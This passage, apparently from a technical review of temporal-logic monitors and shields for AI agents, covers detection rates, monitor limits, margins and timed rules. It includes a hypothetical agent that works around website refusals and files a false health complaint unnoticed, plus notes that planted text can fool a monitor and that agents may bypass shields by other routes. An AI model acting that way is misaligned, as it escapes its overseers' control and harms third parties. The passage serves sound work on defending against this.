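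A better rule used more of the available history, flagging only transfers to recipients that had not appeared in earlier account records instead of flagging every bank transfer. This reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. In most of the flagged runs, however, planted text could make an unknown recipient look familiar. This stopped working in all tests when the rule accepted a recipient only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made, and detection did not fall.

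On R-Judge, a third collection with 571 labelled records, the five rules caught 24% of the unsafe runs, while ContrAgent caught 87%. Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from the benchmark's list of risks, which probably explains much of the difference. It is unknown how well those contracts would handle risks outside the list.

Ferrando states the general limit that if two histories look the same to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor restricted to that view can be right about both. For example, a view that omits the customer's name can't distinguish paying Anna from paying Ben. Ferrando also distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones. If a shield blocks an unapproved payment, the rule "never attempt an unapproved payment" stays violated for the rest of the run, and a shield that relied on this verdict would then block approved payments too. The shield should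 instead check whether the next action is acceptable given the actions that actually took effect, and a separate log should record the attempt.

### Where numbers return

Nearly all of these monitors give true-or-false verdicts. STL can also measure how close a robot is to breaking a rule, because its predicates have margins. A robot 0.6 metres from a person is closer to breaking the half-metre rule than one two metres away. A transfer to the wrong account has no such margin, since it is just as wrong if the account number is off by only one digit. One could count the calls that would have to be added, removed or changed to make a log satisfy the rules, but this would treat a missing identity check as no worse than a missing thank-you message.

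Without a measure of severity, violations of a trivial rule can dominate the results. Xiao and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.7 completed a customer-service task correctly in all four attempts without breaking any rule. The rate was 0% in all three fields tested, mainly because the model often wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbade. Excluding that rule raised the rates to 59%, 26% and 19%.

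Margins return where a rule involves time, money or counts.

| Rule | Margin | Can temporal logic express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm each refund within five minutes. | Minutes to spare | Yes, in MTL or STL |
| No single refund exceeds 42 dollars. | Dollars below the limit | Yes, in STL |
| All refunds together stay under 500 dollars. | Budget left | Only if a counter outside the formula supplies the total |
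| At most three transfers in any hour. | Transfers left | With an outside counter, or a logic with variables that can name separate transfers |
| The chance of a later violation stays below 1%. | Percentage points to spare | No, because it concerns many possible continuations |

STL has no operator for adding up amounts, but if a counter supplies the running total as a signal, $G(\textit{total}\le500)$ is an ordinary formula. Its robustness is the smallest budget left at any time. ContrAgent handles counts, amounts and the volume of text processed this way, although its verdicts are still true or false. Comparing two unlimited counts, as in "never more refunds than approvals", also requires a counter, because a finite automaton has only finitely many states.

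Timed rules are easy to write, but the three benchmark collections that Kekatos and colleagues audited can't test them because none records clock times. They instead demonstrated timed rules on logs they wrote themselves, where a 24-hour rule accepted consent given 12 hours earlier and rejected consent given 48 hours earlier. Ferrando points out that counting events instead of time is risky, because if a monitor ignores some events, "within the last six events" covers a longer period than the designer intended.

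The probability of a future violation has to come from a model of the agent. Suppose an agent opened a customer's record before checking identity in 200 logged runs, and later broke a rule in 30 of them. A monitor could then report a 15% risk whenever the agent repeats that sequence. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier system, ProbGuard, that estimates such risks and intervenes above a threshold. The estimate describes one agent with one group of users, and it can become wrong if the model is updated or an attacker adapts. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since its guarantee requires new runs to resemble the old ones.

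### Unintended actions on real websites

To see how far such rules reach, suppose a company is testing an agent with live internet access. When a website refuses a request, the agent works around the restriction instead of stopping. On another site, it submits a false complaint about a restaurant to the city's health department, and nobody at the company notices for two months.

The company could have written one useful rule in advance: during an evaluation, never submit anything to a site outside the test list.

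$$G(\textit{submit}\rightarrow\textit{site on test list})$$

This rule would have blocked the complaint regardless of its content, so there would have been no need to judge whether it was true. But the rule works only if every submission passes through the shield, which is one of Ferrando's conditions for prevention. An agent that can also run programs may reach the site by a route the shield does not cover. Turning off internet access is a cruder version of the same rule, but it leaves fewer routes to guard.

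Getting around a restriction is harder to define. "After a site refuses a request, do not contact it again until a person approves" is a clear temporal rule that would catch repeated attempts, but it would miss an agent that gets the same result through another site or tool. Recognizing that workaround requires knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. "After any refusal, do nothing until a person approves" would catch every workaround, but it would also halt the agent after minor errors, such as mistyping a file name.

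A predicate over tool names and arguments cannot determine whether the complaint was false, because that depends on what the text means. In evaluations, the site list makes this check unnecessary, but in ordinary use an assistant may have to fill in forms on sites that nobody listed beforehand. A designer could require the user to approve the exact text and recipient before each submission. The shield can then check that the submitted text is identical to the approved text, but the user has to judge whether it is true.

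A deadline could prevent the two-month delay by requiring a person to review anything an agent submits to an unlisted site within a day of the submission. MTL can express this rule, and a monitor can check it from the log without judging meaning, provided that the log records the submission and the time.
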